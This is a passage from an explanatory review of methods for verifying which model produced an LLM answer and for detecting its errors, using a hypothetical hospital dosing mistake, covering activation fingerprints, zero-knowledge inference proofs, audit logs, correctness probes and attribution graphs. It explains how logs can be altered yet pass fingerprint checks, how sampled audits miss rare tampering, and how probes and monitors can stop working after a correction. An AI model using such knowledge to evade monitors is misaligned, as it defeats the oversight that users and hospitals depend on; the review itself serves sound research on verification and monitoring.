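Karvonen and colleagues averaged these gaps over batches of tokens to distinguish honest runs from altered ones. The method requires no extra computation from the provider. With 300 tokens, they could detect weights reduced to four bits, a common way to save money, with an AUROC above 0.999, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one of the three models, the standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when provider and checker used matching equipment, but not when the honest runs came from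 a mixture of GPUs. An answer like "0.25 mg" is only a few tokens long, so the method is better at checking a service over many answers than at checking a single answer.

Comparing activations helps when checking single answers. The provider multiplies each token's activation vector by a random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and stores the result as a fingerprint. The checker replays the text, computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This version of DiFR detected four-bit weights from two tokens, again with an AUROC above 0.999. An earlier method, TOPLOC, stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. In a hard test, where the provider and checker used different GPUs and the change was a small loss of precision, DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUROC near 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. Karvonen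 and colleagues also criticize TOPLOC's single fixed threshold, which misses changes as small as reduced precision.

Neither kind of fingerprint can show that the model generated the logged text. Someone could change "2.5" to "0.25" in the log, run the altered text through the right model, store the new fingerprints and pass the check. The fingerprints would show only that the model produces those activations when given that text. Altered text is less likely to pass a check of its tokens against an agreed seed, because the seed leaves little choice about which token comes next.

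An auditor can replay a random sample of the records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random replays include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 replays have a 96% chance of including one. This works against a provider who regularly produces false records. But if somebody altered only the nurse's record among the hospital's 100,000, the same 3,200 replays would have about a 3% chance of including it.

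A hospital might not have the weights or a GPU that could run them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this example, in which a hospital workstation sends a clinical record to a medical model in the cloud. The cloud service returns its report with a commitment, a short tag that ties it to one set of activations. The workstation then picks some layers, favouring those that matter most to the output, and the service has to prove that its values for them match the tag. For LLaMA2, this adds 0.97% of the normal running time for the service and 0.12% for the workstation. The method is also up to 48% more robust against attacks meant to evade it than the best earlier method, which requires the checker to have a GPU.

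The service has almost no chance of changing a committed value without detection. But the workstation checks only selected layers, so it has only some probability of catching a wrong output, and Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks do not establish provenance. The checks are still useful to an investigator because they make the log hard to rewrite.

### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can provide a stronger guarantee, but it requires much more computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype in which the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the reply, without revealing anything about the weights, and the checker needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

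Until recently, such proofs were impractically slow for large models. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the remaining figures. The provider must commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and needs to be done only once for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A hospital might pay for that when a dose is disputed,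 but probably not for every question.

The team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Those proofs may not hold for the software people would run, because the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

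After retraining the model, the developer could publish a new commitment, and the hospital could use FlashProve to verify that its answers come from the new weights. The hospital would then not mistake a lucky answer from the old version for a fix. But the proof would not show whether the new weights are any better, because it would certify the origin of "2.5" just as firmly as that of "0.25". If the developer had instead corrected the error with an extra instruction in the prompt, the weights and their commitment would stay the same.

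### Audit trails, legal duties and privacy

To judge a correction, a hospital also needs to know who changed the system between the wrong answer and the right one, and on what evidence. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident record of such changes and decisions, from a model's training data to its use. In their hypothetical example, an assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit notes for doctors. Months after NoteAssist is introduced, a patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often after visits where the doctor used it. The reviewers need to know which version and prompt templates applied at each visit, how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved wider use. In many organisations, this information is scattered across vendors' documents, configuration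 files and emails.

For the dose error, an audit trail would link the retrained weights to the fine-tuning examples, the test results and the person who approved the release. It would also record what the tests covered, so a later reader could see that nobody had tried "mcg" or decimal amounts. Ojewale and colleagues would also record prompts, search indexes and tool definitions as versioned items, so the trail would include a correction made through the prompt. Their framework covers the process around the model, so even thorough documentation doesn't guarantee that a correction is right.

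Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. According to Ojewale and colleagues, these logs let regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and legal obligations. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets a minimum retention period of six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 covers events during operation and does not require providers to record activations, so a provider could comply with logs that are not enough to replay a run. A general chat assistant that a hospital treats as office software may not count as high-risk.

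Customers with sensitive data often want providers to keep less of it. Several providers offer "zero data retention" (ZDR), a promise not to keep customers' requests. Kang (2026) objects in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence the software enforces this promise. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests that customers had marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then made 125 endpoints ineligible for such requests.

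A provider that keeps the promise has no text to replay. The hospital could keep the text and ask the provider to preserve only the old weights and the technical settings, which contain no patient data. After a complaint, the hospital would release only the conversation in question. Stored activations need the same protection as the text, and Baser and colleagues criticize TOPLOC for exposing internal states to the checker.

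Suppose the hospital solves all these problems and has a perfect log of the nurse's question, with every activation, from before and after the correction. The log records exactly what both versions of the model computed for 250 micrograms. It doesn't contain the corrected model's answer for 300 micrograms, even though the weights determine that answer. An engineer can get it by testing the model again or by working out from the activations how the model converts units.

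## How well can a probe on the activations tell that an answer is wrong?

Working out how a model converts units is slow. Training a probe to recognise wrong answers from the model's activations is quicker, so an engineer can try that first. If the probe worked well enough, it could flag doubtful answers to questions that nobody had tested, such as the one about 300 micrograms.

### Building a probe

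The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation h from one layer at one token, multiplies each number in h by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b. A function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is the list of weights, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the total would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be 0.82. A real h has thousands of numbers, so w has thousands of weights. These weights belong to the probe, and the language model's own weights don't change.

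To find w and b, the engineer asks the model many questions with known answers, records h for each reply, and labels it y = 1 if the reply is wrong and y = 0 if it is right. Training then adjusts w and b to make the average of this penalty as small as possible:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When an answer is wrong, a probe that gives a 0.9 probability of error has a log loss of about 0.1, while one that gives 0.1 has a log loss of 2.3. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train probes that predict what a model will do.

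A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 1,000 training labels perfectly even if the activations contain no information about correctness. The engineer therefore has to test it on questions that were not used in training. The engineer also needs separate data to choose which layer and token to read. A model with 32 layers and a reply of 20 tokens has 640 possible places for a probe, and the best of 640 useless probes will look good by luck. For the dose error, the engineer should also keep all phrasings of "250 micrograms" together in either the training or the test questions, or the probe could pass the test by recognising the amount.

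Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Where to read, and how far a probe carries over

Early work mostly read the last token of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead read the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They trained linear probes on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and film reviews. For Mistral 7B Instruct, moving from the last token of the reply to the last token of the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. The best score computed from the model's output alone was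 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics. The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia, from 0.81 to 0.83. In the nurse's case, the probe would read the figure "2.5" rather than the end of any advice that follows it.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, trained a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B that used decision trees instead of the linear formula. It scored the last 16 tokens at five layers and averaged the results, so it did not need to locate the answer within the reply. On mathematical problems, they found that the signal was stronger towards the end of the reply and differed little between layers.

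It is less clear how much a probe can tell before the model answers. Orgad and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question for the two instruction-trained models on trivia, mathematics and a test of pronouns. But Ashok and May's probes, using only activations from the question, could often predict whether a model would refuse to answer or break a required format, but not whether it would get a multiple-choice question wrong. They attribute this failure to the model's lack of the necessary knowledge. Their probes also had to be right about 90% of the time when they made a prediction, which is stricter than ranking answers slightly better than chance.

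Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the nine datasets it had not been trained for. Most results were above 0.5, but the comparison was generous because it counted a reversed ranking as a success. A score computed from the output probabilities did about as well. The probes carried over best between tasks that need similar skills, such as three sets of factual questions. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a probe trained on trivia to find wrong doses. It would need one trained on unit conversions, and perhaps others for drug names and dosing intervals.

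### Probing a sum

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports the published experiment closest to the dose error. The researchers gave 800 addition problems, such as 327 + 471, to the small model Gemma 2 2B and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model got about half of them wrong. The researchers held back 30% of the problems for testing and concentrated on the hundreds digit, where most of the errors occurred.

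One probe learned to recover the digit that the model was about to write, and another learned to recover the correct digit. In the late layers both were right more than 90% of the time, so the activations often contained information about the correct digit even when the model was about to write a different one. The shape of the probe mattered. The ten digits lie roughly on a circle in activation space, and a probe that tried to place them along a straight line failed. A probe with two weight vectors succeeded by reading an angle:

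digit = (10 / 2π) × atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

where atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. An engineer who had tried only the straight line might have concluded that the digit wasn't there.

Sun and colleagues turned these readings into an error detector by checking whether the two digits differed. They also trained detectors directly on right and wrong answers. Most versions were more than 90% accurate, against 50% for guessing.

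The second probe might simply have learned to add the numbers in the question. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5, and these could already read each digit of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy. But probes could recover the first digit of the sum only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have recovered that digit at layer 5 too. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine a partial and noisy result that the model has computed but doesn't fully use.

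The detectors were also about 85% accurate on the written steps of word problems, with no further training. The word problems involved only addition and the model had to write each step as an equation, so they tested the same skill in a different setting. The result fits what Orgad and colleagues found.

Detecting errors was much easier than repairing them. The best detector flagged 200 of 685 written steps, and 178 of those were wrong. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, it corrected 21 of the 178. With most wordings of the request, it left all 22 correct flagged steps unchanged. Piotrowski and colleagues also ask a model to reconsider only when its answer gets a low score, because models that review every answer tend to change some right answers to wrong ones.

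### Readable does not mean used

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe reads from its activations. Later layers multiply the activation vector h by their own matrices. If changing h along the probe's direction w barely changes the results, the probe can detect a clear difference between right and wrong answers that has little or no effect on the output.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. On 1,000 of the questions, they replaced the answer's tokens with averaged inputs, after which the model could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original layer 30 activation at a single token, the line break just after the answer, brought back about 74% of this ability. Restoring the activations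 at the tokens shortly after the line break brought back none of it, although probes could also predict the model's verdict from those activations.

Removing an activation can also mislead. When Kumaran and colleagues removed only the activation at the line break, nothing changed, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. An engineer who wants to know which signals matter for the dose error therefore needs to experiment on the computation, and a probe can at most suggest where to start. A correction that erased only an unused signal would stop the probe from detecting the error without changing any answers.

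The same study reports one of the highest scores in this literature, but for predicting the model's later verdict on its own answer rather than whether the answer was right. A probe at the line break predicted this verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.908 for the best prediction from the model's visible behaviour. Among wrong answers only, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would still miss about two errors in three. The activations also weakly indicated which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that it changed on a second attempt, the AUROC for identifying the successful changes from activations was 0.614, while predictions from behaviour did no better than chance.

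### Errors that the model repeats

In the example from the first section, the model starts its figure with "2" three times in five, so asking it several times would show that its answers differ. If the model had firmly learned that a milligram is 100 micrograms, it might answer 2.5 every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most probable answer to each question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a larger share of the errors left to correct in larger models.

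Every type of detector did worse on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of a method that measures disagreement between repeated answers fell from 0.88 to 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset declined less. Across four models and two datasets, their AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Orgad and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained probes to recognise different kinds of error. Questions to which a model kept giving one wrong answer were the hardest to identify in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

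A second model can help, because different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. In one comparison, a probe on the larger second model alone did better than a probe on the model that had produced the answer. This would help a hospital whose provider keeps its model's activations private. But a probe on another model's activations provides evidence only about the answer, not about what went wrong inside the first model or whether a correction removed the fault.

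### How many errors a limited review can find

If a hospital has its pharmacists check only some of the answers, the important measure is how many errors are among the answers that the probe ranks as most doubtful. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested this with three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH.

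Each model solved a problem and then received a second prompt asking it to judge its own solution with a yes or a no. The simpler of the two scores was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The probe read activations at the same point in the same prompt, so the comparison measures what the activations add to the verdict. The probe was nonlinear. It used the outputs of 32 attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention step, and averaged the scores of five small neural networks. Gulati and Wunder chose the heads on the training data by how well each separated right from wrong solutions, and kept the same design for all six combinations of model and dataset.

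They give an identity for the errors that get past a review. Call the share of all errors that the review finds its recall. Suppose that N answers have an error rate π, staff review a share b of them, and the recall is R. There are πN errors, so πN(1 − R) of them remain among the (1 − b)N answers that nobody reviewed. Dividing one by the other gives

residual risk = error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − reviewed share)

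Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and staff review the 50 that the probe ranks as most doubtful. If they catch 30 errors, the recall is 0.3, and 70 errors remain in the other 950 answers, a residual risk of 7.4%. Choosing the 50 at random would catch about 5 errors and leave a residual risk of 10%. Even a perfect ranking would leave 50 errors, or 5.3%, because staff review only 50 answers.

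The table gives the results when staff can review 5% of the answers. Its last column gives the highest recall any score could reach, which is 5% divided by the error rate.

| Model and dataset | Error rate | Recall with the probe | Recall with the YES score | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 48.7% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 40.2% | 30.8% | 61.7% |
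| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 25.4% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found more errors in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma on GSM8K, where reviewing 66 answers would catch 39 of the 80 errors instead of 21. The smallest was for Qwen on MATH, where the YES score was already close to the limit shown in the last column. For Llama on MATH, the probe's recall of 10.1% means that nearly every answer it flagged was wrong. When staff could review more than 5% of answers, the probe stayed ahead on MATH for all three models. On GSM8K, its advantage grew for Llama but shrank towards zero for Gemma and Qwen, and at 20% Gulati and Wunder could no longer establish an advantage for either model.

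AUROC would have hidden some of this. For Qwen on GSM8K, it was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the YES score, a difference that could be chance, yet the probe found clearly more errors at 5% review. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC reflects recall averaged over every possible amount of review:

average recall = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

Reviewing 80% of the answers therefore counts as much as reviewing 5%, although few hospitals would ever check four answers in five.

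They also tried having the model redo the doubtful problems instead of having staff review the answers. The model solved the most doubtful 10% of GSM8K problems five more times and took the majority answer. For Llama, whose YES score was weak, choosing problems with the probe gave 1.22 points higher accuracy than choosing them with the YES score. For Gemma, the two methods gave equal accuracy. Retrying can also do harm. When Llama retried every problem, the majority vote corrected 120 answers but made 28 correct ones wrong.

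The gains depended on training and testing under the same conditions. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The largest drop was for Llama on MATH, from 0.865 to 0.595. In five of the six transfers, the YES score, which requires no labelled answers, did better than the transferred probe. The MATH runs also used lower-precision weights and allowed longer replies, so the cause of the drops is unclear. A provider who switched to lower precision to save money might therefore weaken the hospital's probe without changing what the model had learned about doses.

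A much cruder detector, which used only seven surface features of the solution, such as the number of words, lines and digits, lost less in transfer, at most 0.030. For Llama on MATH it reached 0.771, well above both the transferred probe and the YES score. Wrong solutions in mathematics apparently differ from correct ones partly in these surface features. Such a detector would have very little to work with in an answer as short as "2.5 mg".

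### Whether the probe follows the truth or the model's own judgement

A model's judgement of whether its answer is right is usually correct. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may therefore learn to detect that judgement rather than correctness itself, which would be enough to score well on most tests. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated judgement from correctness by collecting wrong answers that the model endorses and right answers that it rejects.

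The reason conflicts are informative is easiest to see in a simplified version of Lu's model. Let t be a vector that a right answer adds to the activation and a wrong answer subtracts. Let s be a vector that the activation gains when the model endorses its answer and loses when it rejects it. Right answers that the model endorses then contain t + s, and wrong answers that it rejects contain −t − s. A probe that compares these two groups learns the direction 2t + 2s, and no amount of such data can separate t from s. A wrong answer that the model endorses contains −t + s, while a right answer that it rejects contains t − s. The probe's score for the first of these exceeds its score for the second by

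(2t + 2s)·(2s − 2t) = 4|s|² − 4|t|²

If s is longer than t, the probe rates the wrong answer as more likely to be right.

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions about film actors, training probes on one subject and testing them on the other. The probes were trained only on labels for correctness. In all eight tests, they tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5. Lu also estimated a direction for correctness alone by averaging out the effect of the model's judgement. In all eight transfers between subjects, this direction ranked right answers above wrong ones less often than chance. Within a single subject, it beat chance in only one of eight cases.

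Lu deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only questions to which a model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently, so the results do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The probes were also very simple, each a difference between two averages, and a more elaborate one might find a signal for truth that these missed. But Gulati and Wunder accept that the problem could affect their probe, which uses activations recorded while the model is judging itself. They did not test conflicting cases, so their results show that the probe predicts errors but not which signal it uses to do so.

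In the nurse's case, the difference between the two kinds of probe depends on what caused the error. If the model works out 0.25 but writes 2.5, its own judgement may well conflict with the written answer, and either kind of probe could flag it. If the model has learned that a milligram is 100 micrograms, 2.5 follows from that error. The model would then probably judge the answer correct, and a probe that reads its judgement would not flag it.

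### What a quiet probe shows after a correction

Suppose the developer corrects the dose error and the probe, which used to sound an alarm at 2.5, no longer does. The error may be gone, or the correction may have changed the activations so that the probe no longer works.

In a simple case, a correction adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream at the layer where the probe reads, which changes the probe's total from w·h + b to w·h + b + w·v. If w·v is −3, a wrong answer that used to score σ(2) = 0.88 now scores σ(−1) = 0.27, so an alarm set at 0.5 no longer goes off even if the answer is still wrong. Fine-tuning can have the same effect less visibly, since changing the weights changes h in ways that nobody specified.

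Training can also make a signal unreadable by any probe researchers have tried. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how well linear probes predict a model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Much of what the probes detected was the model's confidence, which anyone can get from the output. Controlling for confidence and the size of the activation removed 60.3% of the signal on average across 14 models.

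Carmichael then tracked the remaining signal in two Pythia models as they trained on the same text. Early on, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss was about 0.3 in both. It ended at 0.246 in the model with 1 billion parameters and at 0.106 in the one with 1.4 billion, even though the larger model became the better of the two at predicting text. More flexible probes did not recover the lost signal. A model can therefore improve at its task while its activations become less informative to a monitor, so good test results after a correction do not imply that the probe still works.

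This finding is limited as evidence about corrections. Carmichael's target was the loss on single tokens, not the correctness of answers. Llama 3.1 8B also scored very low on Carmichael's measure, yet Gulati and Wunder's probes reached AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.865 on an instruction-trained version of the same model. Pythia's training was also vastly longer than any fine-tuning to correct one error. In the Qwen models Carmichael tested, the signal remained after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

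Unless the probe's recall is measured again after a correction, a drop in alarms could mean either that the model makes fewer errors or that the probe misses more of them. Suppose the model got 50 of 1,000 test conversions wrong before the correction and the probe flagged 30 of those, a recall of 60%. Afterwards it flags 3 wrong answers. About 5 errors remain if its recall is still 60%, but all 50 remain if its recall has fallen to 6%. Gulati and Wunder therefore advise validating a probe again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. That would include a new instruction in the prompt as well as new weights.

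A quick check is to give the corrected model the old question with "2.5 mg" already filled in as its answer, and see whether the probe responds. If it doesn't, the probe has stopped working for this error. A response is only mildly reassuring, because planted errors are easier to detect than the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well Gemma distinguished right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0 means not at all. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers, and 5.08 when they supplied unrelated ones.

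Validating the old probe properly requires errors that the corrected model makes by itself. The engineer asks the model new questions, labels the answers and measures the probe's recall on the wrong ones. To help interpret the result, the engineer can also train a fresh probe on the new activations. If the fresh probe finds errors that the old one misses, the correction has probably moved the signal, and the engineer can replace the old probe. If neither probe finds the errors, the signal may be gone, or the remaining errors may be ones that the model repeats and endorses.

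The better the correction, the fewer wrong answers remain for testing the probe. If one conversion in a thousand is still wrong, collecting 50 errors takes about 50,000 labelled answers. For unit conversions this is easy, because a short program can do the division and mark each answer. For a question such as whether a drug suits a particular patient, a pharmacist would have to read every answer. If 50,000 answers contain no errors, the engineer cannot measure the probe's recall, but those right answers are better evidence that the correction worked than a probe that flags no errors.

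## Can inspection find the computation that caused the error?

A probe can flag "2.5" as doubtful, but its score doesn't show which fault produced that answer. To find the fault, an engineer has to trace the computation from the question to the answer, then alter parts of it and see how the answer changes.

### Reading each layer as a token

The quickest way to follow the computation is the logit lens, which a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix U after every block, not only after the last:

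scores after block ℓ = U·hₗ

(Most models also rescale the vector first.) After softmax, the scores show roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that block.

Suppose a model has 32 blocks, and after block 22 the lens gives "0" a probability of 0.55 and "2" a probability of 0.2, but by block 27 "2" is ahead. The model was heading for 0.25 until something in blocks 23 to 27 moved it towards 2.5. If "2" instead leads from the first block where digits appear, a wrong conversion factor is more likely to have caused the error.

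In early blocks the logit lens often produces nonsense, because the vectors there are not yet in the form that the unembedding matrix decodes. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small translation step trained for each block. Some newer tools describe an activation in whole sentences. Like probes, all of these tools only read the activations, so they may find information that later blocks don't use.

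### Patching one run with another

Activation patching tests whether later blocks use an activation. The engineer runs the model on a prompt that leads to the wrong answer, then on one that leads to the right answer, and saves the activations from the second run. The engineer then repeats the first run, replaces one activation with its counterpart from the second run, and lets the remaining blocks compute as usual. If the answer improves, that activation carried information that affects the answer.

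To measure the improvement, let D be the score of "0" minus the score of "2". When their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, D is about −0.4. Suppose D is 2.9 in the right run and 2.2 in the patched run. The patch has then closed this share of the gap:

(D patched − D wrong) / (D right − D wrong) = (2.2 + 0.4) / (2.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.79

Copying in the other direction, from the wrong run into the right one, shows whether the same activation can produce the error.

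The difficult part is choosing the right run. Two runs of the nurse's prompt can't be used, even if one of them ended in 0.25, because their activations are the same until the model samples the first digit. "Convert 250 milligrams to grams" also has the answer 0.25, but a patch at the unit names might fix the answer only because the model is now converting milligrams to grams. A better pair has a sentence before the nurse's question, which is "A milligram is 1,000 micrograms" in the right run and an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the wrong run. The question is then identical in both runs, so a patch at one of its tokens can carry over the conversion factor without changing what the model has to convert. If the hint doesn't correct the answer before any patching, the factor probably isn't the fault. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods,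 stress that the comparison prompt largely defines the task being studied.

Patching takes one run per activation. For 32 blocks and 30 tokens, that is 960 runs for a single pair of prompts. Single neurons, the individual units of the feedforward layers, are far more numerous. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 229,376 and 350,208 of them in models of two to four billion parameters. Attribution patching therefore estimates all the effects at once:

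estimated effect = (a right − a wrong) × ∂D/∂a

Here a is one activation, and the gradient ∂D/∂a is the rate at which D changes for a small change in a. The estimate is exact only if D changes at a constant rate as a changes, so better versions average the gradient over several points between the two runs.

### Splitting activations into features

A patch replaces a whole vector, which may carry the amount, the units and much else. A network can represent more properties than its vectors have numbers, because the directions for different properties can overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation as

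h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_D v_D

where each v is a fixed feature direction and each f is the strength of that feature. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong, so one might stand for metric units and another for decimal fractions.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder uses a few active features to approximate a feedforward step's output from its input. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a transcoder for every feedforward step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each had 131,072 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and at most 128 could be active at once. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both leave a remainder that their features don't reproduce, and no feature would identify a fault there.

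Named features have not made errors or other properties easier to detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes on 113 classification tasks. The researchers chose the best available probe for each task. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose one built on sparse autoencoder features for only 14 tasks, and adding such probes to the pool slightly lowered overall performance. This is consistent with the DeepMind team's disappointing results. A plain probe is probably the better choice for an engineer who only wants to detect errors. Features are more useful for tracing how one part of a computation led to another.

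### Attribution graphs and wrong steps

Once transcoders replace the feedforward steps, the engineer can calculate how much one feature contributes to another. In the simplest case, a feature of strength f adds f·v to the residual stream, a later feature reads along a direction r, and the contribution is f × (v·r). An algorithm works backwards from the output token and keeps the strongest contributions, producing an attribution graph whose nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens. For the dose error, a path might lead from "micrograms" through a feature for hundredths to the digit "2".

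Zhao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, used such graphs to look for wrong steps in written reasoning. In their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), they first replace the model's feedforward layers with transcoders. The modified model then solves problems step by step, and they build an attribution graph at the last token of each step. They keep the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and reduce them to a list of numbers, the step's "structural fingerprint". The list includes how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in, how densely they connect and how confident the model is in its next token. Finally, they train a classifier made of many small decision trees to distinguish the fingerprints of right and wrong steps.

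The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They used a larger Llama model to judge whether each step was correct. For the logic and arithmetic problems, they also checked the steps with a program and kept only the steps where the two results matched. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be correct in itself but start from a wrong number.

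| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that were wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| AUROC of the best score from the output | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUROC of the better of two probes | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Right steps that CRV flags when it catches 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three, but it would make a poor alarm. About 12 in every 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, and a threshold that catches 11 of them also flags about 366 correct steps. Building a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more computation than running a probe, and Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor.

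Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that the graphs contain a signal, but their comparison with probes is only weak evidence that ordinary activations lack one. The probes did little better than guessing, and on two of the three datasets the linear probe did best on the token embeddings, before any block had run. Sun and colleagues' arithmetic probes, which used the activations at the equals sign, did much better. Zhao and colleagues instead averaged the activations over a whole step, though they report that using only the last token worked slightly worse.

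Most of the signal also came from fairly simple properties of the graphs. When the researchers left out the strength and influence of the features, the share of correct arithmetic steps wrongly flagged as errors rose from 37% to 49%. Leaving out the measures of the graph's shape raised it only to 39%. A graph built just before the model wrote an arithmetic step already gave an AUROC of 0.86, so errors were partly detectable before the model wrote them.

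The classifiers transferred badly between subjects. When tested on GSM8K, CRV reached 0.57 after training on arithmetic, which was below the best score from the output, and 0.44 after training on logic, which was worse than guessing. Of the six possible transfers, only the one from arithmetic to logic beat the best score from the output. A classifier trained on all three subjects nearly matched the single-subject classifier on arithmetic and slightly beat the one on GSM8K, so a single classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on examples of each. A hospital would need labelled examples of wrong doses before CRV could detect them.

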